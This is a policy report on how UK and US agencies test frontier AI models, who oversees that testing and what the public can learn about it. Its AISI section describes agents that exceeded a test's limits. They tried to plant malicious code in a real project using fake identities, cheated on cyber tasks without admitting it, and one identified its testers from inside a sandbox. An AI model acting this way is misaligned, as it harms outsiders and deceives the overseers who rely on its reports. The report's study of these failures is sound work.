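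These are good reasons to hide the attack, but weaker reasons to delay the advice. In December the NSA told people to move faster without publishing a method or naming an algorithm. It could probably have given the same advice in the summer if it already knew enough. Whether it knew enough depends on when the discoveries were made, and the companies withheld those dates. The government acted quickly if the serious results came only in November, but it kept the public waiting for about five months if they came in July.

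Organisations that bought long-lasting equipment during that time may have lost the most. In its press release, the NSA warned that the algorithms that verify a device's built-in software can be difficult to update, and that a poor choice when buying could mean replacing the hardware. A water company that installed new control equipment in September may now have to replace it, when it could have asked for post-quantum protection if it had known.

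People with long-term secrets were also exposed. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Anyone who copied a medical record or a diplomat's message in August still has it, whatever the sender does afterwards. With an earlier warning, organisations that were already prepared could have switched their encryption sooner. Few organisations can do that within weeks, so a warning could not have protected everything sent that autumn.

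The AI companies had the information from the start. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved the migration of their own systems up from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. They have not disclosed when they decided to do so. A company that knew in the summer could have started migrating while its customers were still planning around the federal deadlines of the 2030s.

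The NSA may have had its own reason to want the delay. If it could already exploit the same weaknesses, it would lose a source of intelligence when others moved to stronger encryption. Soghoian called whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses "the question underneath all of this", and only people with access to classified information can answer it. There is no evidence that the NSA delayed the warning for this reason. According to VandeHei, the agency issued the warning sooner than even the companies had expected, which is some evidence against the suspicion.

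It is also unclear whether the equities process applied. Soghoian thinks it probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. The charter refers to vulnerabilities in "information systems and technologies", which could include an algorithm that those systems use. But the process relies on the government notifying a manufacturer, who then fixes the product, and no single manufacturer can fix elliptic-curve cryptography. No official has said whether the board considered the discoveries. The companies say they and the government consulted each other, but hospitals, banks and other users of the encryption had no known representative in those discussions.

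NIST, which sets the civilian encryption standards, was the obvious agency to explain the problem to those users. It published one short statement on December 3 that named no algorithms and promised a faster timetable for retiring the older ones. This left the NSA as the main official source of technical advice, although many cryptographers distrust it because documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that it had tried to weaken encryption standards. The advice to adopt post-quantum encryption appears sound. Outside experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) also recommended moving quickly, but they had to judge the advice without seeing the discoveries that prompted the warning.

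## How does the United Kingdom test models, and how open is it?

The United Kingdom tests frontier models mainly through AISI, a civilian research body with no spying role. AISI publishes hacking scores for named American models, and in August 2026 it reported an embarrassing incident in which a model it was testing acted against real people. But it keeps its detailed methods confidential, along with most of the terms on which companies give it access. It also works with GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which freedom of information law does not cover.

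### A civilian tester with ties to GCHQ

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), the institute is "not a regulator", does not certify any model as safe, and leaves release decisions to the companies. No Act of Parliament appears to establish it or to let it demand a model from a company. Ministers could therefore rename or redirect it as easily as Commerce Secretary Lutnick did with its American counterpart.

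AISI's access to models depends on voluntary agreements. It described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2025, signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind that December, and announced a partnership with Microsoft on May 5, 2026, the same day CAISI announced its own. The British government has also published short, non-binding memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, but these mostly concern economic uses of AI and don't settle who in government may see a test result or how long testers may keep what a company gives them.

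AISI also depends on the US government, because most of the models it wants to test are American. As written, Lutnick's June export-control order applied to British officials too. Commerce later lifted the order, and by late July AISI was testing Mythos 5.

The US review framework of July 31 has not ended this kind of access. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The test was a response to incidents that came to light in July and August, so it almost certainly took place after US officials had finished the framework.

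Like the NSA, GCHQ combines attack and defence. It intercepts foreign communications and hacks foreign systems, while its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helps protect British networks. But the UK gives the public testing of models to a different department.

The two organisations are still close. AISI and the NCSC have published joint work on how defenders can use AI and how to report weaknesses in a model's safeguards. AISI measures how fast models' hacking abilities are improving, and the NCSC is one of the bodies that turn such findings into advice for businesses. Adam Beaumont, AISI's director in December 2025, was previously GCHQ's chief AI officer.

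It is not public whether GCHQ writes test tasks for AISI, uses unreleased models itself, or receives detailed findings. If an AISI test uncovered a zero-day and the NCSC learned of it, GCHQ could face the same conflict as the NSA between repairing the flaw and exploiting it. GCHQ published an outline of its process for such decisions in 2018, but it is unclear how flaws found in AISI's tests would enter that process.

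### What did AISI's 2026 tests find?

AISI tests models on isolated hacking puzzles and on simulated networks, called ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network, and AISI later used it to test Kimi K3. Another, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a big improvement in multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones from start to finish.

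OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second. It completed the attack in two of ten attempts but did not solve Cooling Tower, according to a summary by the blogger ypyl (2026), *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities*. AISI also gave it 95 separate tasks, and it solved 71.4% of the expert-level ones. No model had solved any task at that level before April 2025. One reverse-engineering task, which required figuring out how a program works without its source code, took GPT-5.5 just over ten minutes and human experts several hours.

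A newer version of Mythos Preview did better in May, completing The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to AISI results quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models on The Last Ones with confidence. Two equally capable models would differ by at least this much about one time in six, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. The network also had no active defences, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* pointed out. AISI is building harder tests with defences that respond to the attacker.

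AISI also estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Tasks would become almost three times as long in a year at the earlier rate, and almost six times as long at the revised rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI was not sure whether they marked a new, faster trend.

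AISI found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind, but its estimate covered five subjects, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

AISI has also published problems with its own measurements. In July it reported that all five frontier models it had checked for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A score can therefore overstate a model's skill unless someone reads the record of how the model got its answers.

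### What AISI withholds

AISI's 2024 policy is still its clearest public statement on secrecy. The institute keeps details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests, and aims to publish "a select portion" of its results. It restricts information that is proprietary, sensitive or related to national security. The policy contains no deadline for publishing results and no rule on whether a company can object to publication.

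The first reason is persuasive for test questions but weaker for general descriptions of a test, and AISI has published quite a lot about its ranges. It also offers Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, for free, so outsiders can build similar tests even though they can't repeat the confidential ones.

AISI also has to hide some things from the models. In April 2026, it reported that an AI agent inside one of its isolated test systems had identified the institute by name, worked out who was operating it, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that knows who is testing it may behave differently, which can make a test less useful even if no one leaks it.

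AISI has become more open about individual models over time. An undated article in the business magazine Raconteur reported that AISI had tested 22 unnamed models but published only two detailed evaluations. By 2026 it was regularly publishing scores for named models. But AISI chooses what to publish, so readers still can't tell which unfavourable results it has left out.

### The July 2026 incident

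On the morning of July 28, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. They found that an AI agent had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. Staff contained the incident within about an hour, but the agents' unauthorised activity had begun on July 25.

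AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, says that the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth.

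AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it acknowledged that some actions had limited effects. Anthropic wrote that the actions "impacted real people and organizations". These statements can both be true, because the model deceived and contacted strangers but its most serious attempts failed. One member of the public suspected that the code was malicious and opened it on an isolated system. AISI conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

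The institute had created some of the conditions for the incident. It had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, as it normally did in its tests. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within its intended limits. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. It admitted it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved.

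This makes the case different from the incidents Anthropic disclosed on July 30. In those, a mistake in an outside partner's test system connected Claude models to the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

AISI published its report a week after discovering the problem, and the report described AISI's own errors. Before publication, AISI told GitHub, the platform that hosts the project, and worked with it to notify the users involved. This is good evidence that a government tester can report a serious failure quickly without revealing a dangerous method, but weaker evidence that AISI would disclose a failure nobody else could see. In this case, strangers had already received the agent's messages and the code was on a public website.

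The report named only two of the seven models, and AISI did not identify the maintainer or the project. Protecting the maintainer is easy to justify, but leaving the other five models unnamed is harder, because readers can't see which ones behaved well under the same conditions.

AISI then searched its older tests for similar behaviour. By early August it had scanned about 40,000 records containing nearly four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI also promised live monitoring, closer control of network connections, and checks that each task can be solved as intended. Staff must now justify internet access for a test instead of granting it by default.

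### What did AISI and Anthropic publish in October?

AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on October 23. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) summarises AISI's study of why the model ignored the limits of its task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the study in full.

The researchers replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet access. A model working on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary, so they added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. When asked directly after about four edits, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged that an attack would harm someone and was not allowed. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even after 16 edits.

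The researchers then added a section that explicitly told the model not to attack. It still attacked in three of 25 samples, which Järviniemi and colleagues found concerning, but the instruction did stop most attacks. AISI's failure to clearly prohibit attacks in July may therefore have mattered a lot, although a prohibition alone would not have made the test safe.

In a wider test, the team ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of samples, and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% or fewer. GPT-6 Astra usually suspected that the responses it received were fake, so its rate may be different on the real internet.

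Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to recognise that their conduct was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment, meaning a stronger inclination to respect their limits. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about this.

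Anthropic called its model's behaviour severe, according to Arghire (2026) in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*. The company and AISI had shared their findings. A few researchers at each had access to the complete records of what the model did, and a larger group saw versions with sensitive information removed.

AISI had run the test and Anthropic had made the model, so neither was a disinterested investigator. AISI therefore arranged for METR, the nonprofit evaluation group, to conduct an independent review. In August AISI and METR were still discussing its scope, and in October AISI was sharing the records and giving METR access. METR is more independent than AISI or Anthropic, but it had worked with AISI on demonstrations for the government's 2023 AI summit. AISI's August report does not mention a review by a regulator or a parliamentary committee.

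### Freedom of information and national security

Anyone can ask DSIT for AISI's records under the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000. The department normally has 20 working days to answer. If it refuses, the requester can complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator who can order disclosure. Either side can appeal the Commissioner's decision to a tribunal.

The UK's Freedom of Information Act does not apply to GCHQ, which includes the NCSC, so a request for GCHQ's records has no legal force. Someone who wants the NSA's records can request them and sue if the agency refuses.

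Section 23 of the Act also protects information that other departments hold about the security agencies. It covers anything that GCHQ, MI5, MI6 or certain other bodies supplied, directly or indirectly, and anything that relates to them. The exemption is absolute, so the department doesn't have to show that disclosure would do harm or consider whether the public would benefit. If an NCSC expert wrote one of AISI's hacking tasks, DSIT could withhold that task even if releasing it would do no harm.

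Section 24 exempts information that section 23 doesn't cover if withholding it is "required for the purpose of safeguarding national security". This exemption is qualified, so DSIT must release the information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Suppose AISI, without help from GCHQ, found that a model could disable a type of hospital equipment. DSIT would have a good case for withholding the method but a weaker one for withholding the fact that AISI had tested the model.

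A department may refuse to confirm or deny that it holds information covered by either section. It may also cite the two sections as alternatives, without saying which applies, to avoid disclosing whether a security agency was involved. A minister can support the refusal by signing a certificate, which is conclusive evidence that the exemption applies. A requester can challenge the certificate before a tribunal, but under section 24 the tribunal considers only whether the minister had reasonable grounds for issuing it.

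Under American law, by contrast, information must be properly classified to qualify for the national security exemption. In the UK, a "Secret" marking does not by itself exempt a document, and a department can apply section 23 or 24 to an unmarked one.

Other exemptions may matter more for ordinary test results. DSIT could cite an AI company's commercial interests, a duty of confidence, harm to relations with the United States, or ongoing research it intends to publish. No published decision by the Information Commissioner or a tribunal appears to address whether sections 23 and 24 cover AISI's evaluations, so it is unclear how much information a determined requester could get.

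### Which committees can question AISI and GCHQ?

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee examines DSIT's work and can question AISI's staff and the responsible ministers, usually in public. The Public Accounts Committee can investigate how AISI spends its money. House of Lords committees and the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy can also take evidence on AI testing. None of these committees has routine access to secret intelligence.

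GCHQ answers to the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the committee examines the agency's spending, administration and policy, and some of its operations. It can read secret material and mostly meets in private. But ministers can withhold particularly sensitive information from it, and the prime minister can have passages removed from its reports to Parliament if they would harm the agencies' work.

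If GCHQ staff helped AISI test an unreleased model, each committee might be able to examine only part of the test. The science committee could ask AISI about it but would not normally see GCHQ's records. The Intelligence and Security Committee could ask GCHQ, but its authority over other departments depends on a memorandum with the prime minister, and it is unclear whether that memorandum would let it examine AISI's part.

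### How the UK compares with the United States

The biggest difference is in what the two governments publish about American models.

| What can be secret | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | AISI has published broad criteria for choosing models, but not the full terms of access | The executive order is public, but the review framework is not |
| Test materials | AISI keeps detailed methods confidential but describes its ranges and shares its software | The NSA's benchmark is classified, while CAISI uses some public tests |
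| Results | AISI publishes selected scores for named American and Chinese models | CAISI has mostly published results for Chinese models, and the NSA has published none from its benchmark |
| Decisions | AISI makes no formal decision about release, and any private government advice is unpublished | The NSA's director can designate a model without telling the public |

The UK is open partly because AISI has less to decide, and so has fewer rules to hide. It has no threshold for covered models and no list of trusted partners. If Parliament gave it the power to delay a release, companies would have a stronger claim to see its criteria, but ministers might also find more reasons to keep them secret.

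Comparing the results is fairer, because both governments test the same companies' models. The clearest example is GPT-6 Astra, which AISI tested before release. AISI published an unfavourable result in September 2026, when CAISI was issuing no comparable reports on American models.

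## Who oversees the US testing agencies?

Congress does most of the oversight, but about a dozen committees share it and none is responsible for the whole testing system. The intelligence committees can ask to see the NSA's classified tests, and the science committees can question CAISI. Inspectors general and Congress's own auditors could also examine the tests, but they don't appear to have published anything about them. Since May 2026, lawmakers from both parties have been writing to the administration about its rules for AI models, but no detailed written answer appears to be public.

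### The intelligence and armed services committees

The National Security Act of 1947 requires intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their intelligence activities, including significant failures and significant planned activities. Agencies must also give either committee material about these activities on request. Both duties are subject to due regard for protecting sensitive sources and methods, which gives agencies some room to delay.

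It is unclear whether testing a commercial AI model is an intelligence activity, because the Act doesn't fully define the term. If the NSA uses a model to break into a foreign ministry's network, that is plainly an intelligence activity. But if the NSA gives an unreleased American model 20 hacking tasks to find out whether it is a covered frontier model, the agency could call the test cybersecurity work instead. The committees can still ask about the test if they know it exists, and they have leverage because they help set the agency's budget.

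The armed services committees oversee the NSA because it is part of the Defense Department. By law, the Defense Secretary must notify them in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation and brief them every quarter on offensive operations. These rules cover operations against real targets, so they don't apply to a test on a simulated network. If the military later used an exploit that a model had found during a test, the committees might learn about the operation without learning where the exploit came from.

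Both pairs of committees do most of their work on the NSA in secret, so the public record probably understates what they know. Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, criticised Executive Order 14409 on the day Trump signed it. In his office's *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026), he called the order a rehash of earlier proposals, including some from the intelligence bills his committee had passed in each of the last three years. Two months later, he signed a public letter asking which officials evaluate models and under what legal authority. Either officials had not told him, or they had told him in secret and he wanted the public to know too.

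An intelligence committee can vote to publish classified information if it decides this would serve the public interest. If the president objects in writing to a Senate committee's decision, the full Senate can decide. Congress has rarely used this procedure, so a senator who thinks the public should know about a test result will normally have to persuade the agency to declassify it.

### Testing falls between committees

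The table shows the main committees for each part of the testing system, though their responsibilities overlap. It leaves out the committees that control spending.

| Part of the system | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Science | Commerce |
| NSA | Intelligence, Armed Services | Intelligence, Armed Services |
| ONCD | Oversight | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
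| White House science office | Science | Commerce |
| CISA | Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| Export controls on models | Foreign Affairs | Banking |

If senators wanted to know why OpenAI had to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, the Commerce Committee could ask CAISI for its test results, and the Intelligence Committee could ask the NSA for its assessment of the model. The request to OpenAI reportedly came from ONCD and the White House science office, which answer to two different committees. Each committee could get an accurate account of one office's part without learning who made the decision.

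White House involvement makes oversight harder. Presidents often claim executive privilege, a right to keep their aides' advice confidential, and senior aides have refused to testify on that ground. Congress has a stronger claim to question the heads of ONCD and the science office than to question the president's chief of staff, because it created both offices by law and the Senate confirms their directors.

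In October 2026, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead*, 2026). The group began work that month with a 120-day deadline and told AI labs to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The intelligence committees oversee Clayton's office, so they have the best claim to information about the task force. But much of its work concerns the safety of commercial products, which other committees know better.

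Some senators want a new committee on AI. Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In a letter released in November, Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee that would work alongside the existing committees and have the "power and resources" to keep up with the technology (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Chris Van Hollen, who is running against Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate's Democrats, instead proposed a joint committee and stronger oversight by the existing ones (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Democrats were still debating the best approach in late November (Associated Press, 2026, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

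Congress has created new oversight committees before. It set up the present intelligence committees in the 1970s, after investigations found serious abuses by the CIA, the FBI and the NSA that the existing committees had failed to stop. A new AI committee could follow a test from CAISI to the NSA to the White House, but only if its staff had clearances and the intelligence committees agreed to share their access.

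### What has Congress asked for?

In May 2026, after reports that the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access to Mythos, House members wrote to ONCD asking for "clear, consistent criteria" on when to expand, limit or delay access to a model, according to the letter published by Representative Latta's office. In June, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked its chairman for a hearing with Treasury Secretary Bessent and Commerce Secretary Lutnick about AI policy (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

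Republicans have asked questions too. In a June letter, Senator Ted Budd supported the NSA's involvement in testing but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". CAISI released its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 within the next month, possibly in response to his letter. Both models were Chinese, so the releases were not a return to publishing on American models.

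The most detailed request came on August 3 from Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, all Democrats. Senator Gillibrand's office's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) contains nine questions for six officials. The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Among other things, they wanted to know:

- what standards the government uses to decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict
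- whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking process
- how a company can see the evidence, respond to it and appeal
- how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk
- what legal authority officials have when they ask a company to change a model, including informally, and how they record such requests

The last question matters most for the dispute over whether the system is voluntary, because a written record of informal requests would let an inspector general or a later Congress find out what officials told a company in private.

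The senators did not address their letter to the NSA's director, who decides which models are covered, or to the Defense Secretary. Senator Gillibrand sits on both the Intelligence and Armed Services committees, according to her office's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), so she has other ways to question the NSA. But she can't normally repeat in public what she learns in a classified briefing.

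Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework and submitted edits in late July, according to a Politico report relayed by Fortune (2026). Companies can have good reasons to comment on rules that affect them, but agencies normally let everyone else comment too. Two Democratic senators, who had less influence over the framework than the companies did, wrote to administration officials in early October about the industry's influence on it, as Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. A civil society coalition also asked for the framework's release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

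Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, made a different request on September 24, asking Secretary of State Marco Rubio for formal discussions between the National Security Council, AI developers and cyber experts (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). Young warned that AI-enabled attacks could hit hospitals and electric grids. His proposal would help officials understand the threat, but it would not by itself give Congress or the public any test results.

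Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, the Republican who chairs the Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity panel, wrote to Clayton and science adviser Michael Kratsios in October. They asked that CAISI get enough money and expertise and that qualified outside testers work alongside the government, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. In another letter to Clayton on November 17, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), they asked his task force to bring AI companies, NIST, CISA and others together to defend the country's networks. They also wanted NIST to develop methods for evaluating defensive AI tools.

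Officials may have answered some of these letters privately or briefed the senators in secret. In 2017, the Justice Department advised that individual members of Congress, including a committee's senior minority member, can't conduct formal oversight without the committee's authority, so agencies may choose whether to answer them.

### Subpoenas after January 3

Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, which legally require a person to testify or produce documents. The majority party usually controls this power. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections and take over on January 3, 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the investigations Democrats plan. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming House speaker, has promised an investigation into Nvidia, Lutnick and the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, but it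 may not cover model testing.

A committee could get further than Protect Democracy has under FOIA, because that law's exemptions don't authorise agencies to withhold information from Congress. The government could still claim executive privilege or insist on secure handling of classified pages. If an official defied a subpoena, the House could hold them in contempt, but the Justice Department seldom prosecutes an official who is following the president's instructions. The House could also sue, but that can take years. House Democrats subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in 2019, and he did not testify until 2021.

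It might be quicker to subpoena the AI companies. They have seen at least a draft of the framework and received the government's messages about trusted partners. A company has less reason than the White House to risk contempt, and executive privilege belongs to the president. But the company's lawyers would probably want the government's permission before handing over anything classified.

### Which bills would require disclosure?

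The FRONTIER Act has the clearest publication requirements of the main federal bills, but they would apply to companies, not to the agencies that test models. The annual intelligence and defence bills are the most natural places for Congress to require reports from the NSA. Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass before January 3 will expire, and its sponsors would have to start again.

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363) on June 18, 2026, and the House science committee approved it unanimously a week later. The bill would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice its 2026 budget, according to Roll Call. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody knew how much the center needed.

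The bill would keep testing voluntary and prohibit the center from making or enforcing regulations, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. A president would find it harder to abolish or move an office that Congress had established by law. But Roll Call mentions no requirement to publish test results or send them to Congress. Without one, the center could be established by law and still publish nothing about American models.

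Obernolte and five members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) describes it as a stand-alone version of part of the Great American AI Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require frontier developers to produce model cards (also called system cards), undergo independent audits and report incidents, with stricter rules for larger companies. Large developers would also have to publish a document about their approach to risk.

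The bill resembles California's SB 53 and has similar thresholds for a catastrophic risk, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk. It also has the same limits on what the public would learn from a test. A company would have to report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of model weights or loss of control of a model, but probably not a high score on the NSA's benchmark.

Unlike SB 53, the bill would let the federal government issue emergency orders. A company that violated one could face civil penalties of up to $10 million per day, and a person who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years. Emergency orders would give officials a power designed for dangerous models, so they would have less need to stretch export-control law, as Commerce arguably did in June.

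The bill has made little progress. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI systems. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the bill went to the House energy and science committees on the day it was introduced. Even among the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee by mid-September, none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

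The House Intelligence Committee approved its 2027 authorisation bill on July 20. The bill would increase funding for AI and broaden oversight powers, according to *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026). The House and Senate each have a version of the annual defence bill, H.R. 8800 and S. 4784. The Senate version contains many reporting requirements and would restrict some officials' travel until they meet certain goals, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026).

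Congress could use either bill to make the NSA report every decision on whether a model is covered, along with the score and the reasons. It is unclear whether any current version does this. The reports would go to committees, not the public, unless Congress also required an unclassified summary, as it did for the yearly reports on zero-days. Intelligence bills also have classified annexes, so a reporting requirement could itself be secret. Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, so a requirement in that bill is more likely to become law than one in a separate AI bill.

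In October, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would apply to companies with Defense Department AI deals worth at least $100 million, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). These companies would have to tell the department how they protect their models, who has access to the weights, and whether a model has evaded its safeguards or acted without instructions.

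A company would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report a significant vulnerability or worrying behaviour. It would have to certify at least every 90 days that its information was still accurate and complete. The Defense Secretary would have 180 days to write the detailed rules.

These reports would go to the Pentagon, not the public, so they would help it supervise the labs without helping anyone supervise the Pentagon or the NSA. The bill might also leave out Anthropic, an important company that was not among the eight covered by the department's new AI agreements in May. Whether the bill applied to Anthropic could depend on how it treated earlier contracts.

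### Inspectors general and auditors

An inspector general investigates waste, abuse and lawbreaking inside an agency and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. The NSA has one, as do the departments of Defense, Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security, and another covers the intelligence agencies as a group. Inspectors general can read classified records and subpoena documents from companies. They can recommend changes but can't order an agency to make them.

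The NSA's inspector general could check whether the director applies the secret threshold consistently to different companies' models, which the companies can't do themselves. The office could then publish an unclassified summary of whether the process was fair, without disclosing any tasks or scores. No inspector general appears to have published such a review.

Inspectors general are not fully independent. The Defense Secretary can stop the department's inspector general from investigating some intelligence matters on national security grounds, though Congress must be told. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. An inspector general who wants to investigate a White House priority now has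 reason to fear dismissal.

The White House has no inspector general. If ONCD or the science office chose trusted partners unfairly, the Commerce Department's inspector general could examine only Commerce's part in the decision.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covers a wider range of agencies. It could study how CAISI chooses models, how it shares results, and whether it has enough money and expertise. The GAO can sue an agency that refuses to hand over records, but not for records about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Under a 2011 directive, intelligence agencies should generally cooperate with the GAO but can withhold information about their core intelligence work. The GAO could therefore audit CAISI more easily than it could audit the NSA's benchmark.

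The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is less useful here. This small independent agency checks whether counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights, and it has published detailed reports on NSA surveillance. Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, which left it with one member and without the quorum it needs for most official work. It does not appear to have regained a quorum. Even a full board would have little authority over tests of hacking ability, unless the tested models were also used in counterterrorism surveillance.

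Courts can review a test only if someone with a legal injury sues, but most people affected by a secret decision don't know about it. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of a case, which sometimes ends the case. A special court approves some NSA surveillance, but it has no role in testing AI models.

### Reporting misconduct in a classified test

Suppose an NSA analyst discovers that a supervisor has lowered a model's score below the threshold as a favour to its developer. The analyst can lawfully report this to an inspector general. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. If it is, the agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't pass on the complaint, the analyst can contact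 the committees directly, after notifying the agency and following its instructions for protecting the information.

The law applies to an "urgent concern", which includes a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity but not a disagreement about policy. An analyst can't use the law just because they think the threshold is too high. The agency might also argue that testing a commercial model is not an intelligence activity. In 2019, the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld from Congress a complaint about Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president, after the Justice Department concluded that it was not an urgent concern. Congress received the complaint only after the dispute became public.

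Agencies may not revoke intelligence employees' security clearances or otherwise punish them for making lawful reports. But an NSA analyst who is punished anyway generally can't sue under the whistleblower laws and must rely on inspectors general and officials in the executive branch.

CAISI's employees have stronger protection because they are ordinary civil servants. They can take a complaint of retaliation to an independent agency and eventually to court. They can disclose wrongdoing to the public if the information is unclassified and no statute forbids its release. One statute makes it a crime for officials to reveal companies' trade secrets without authorisation, so a CAISI tester could not safely give a reporter a lab's confidential documents. To report wrongdoing that involves classified information, a tester would normally go to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel,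 which handles federal whistleblower complaints.

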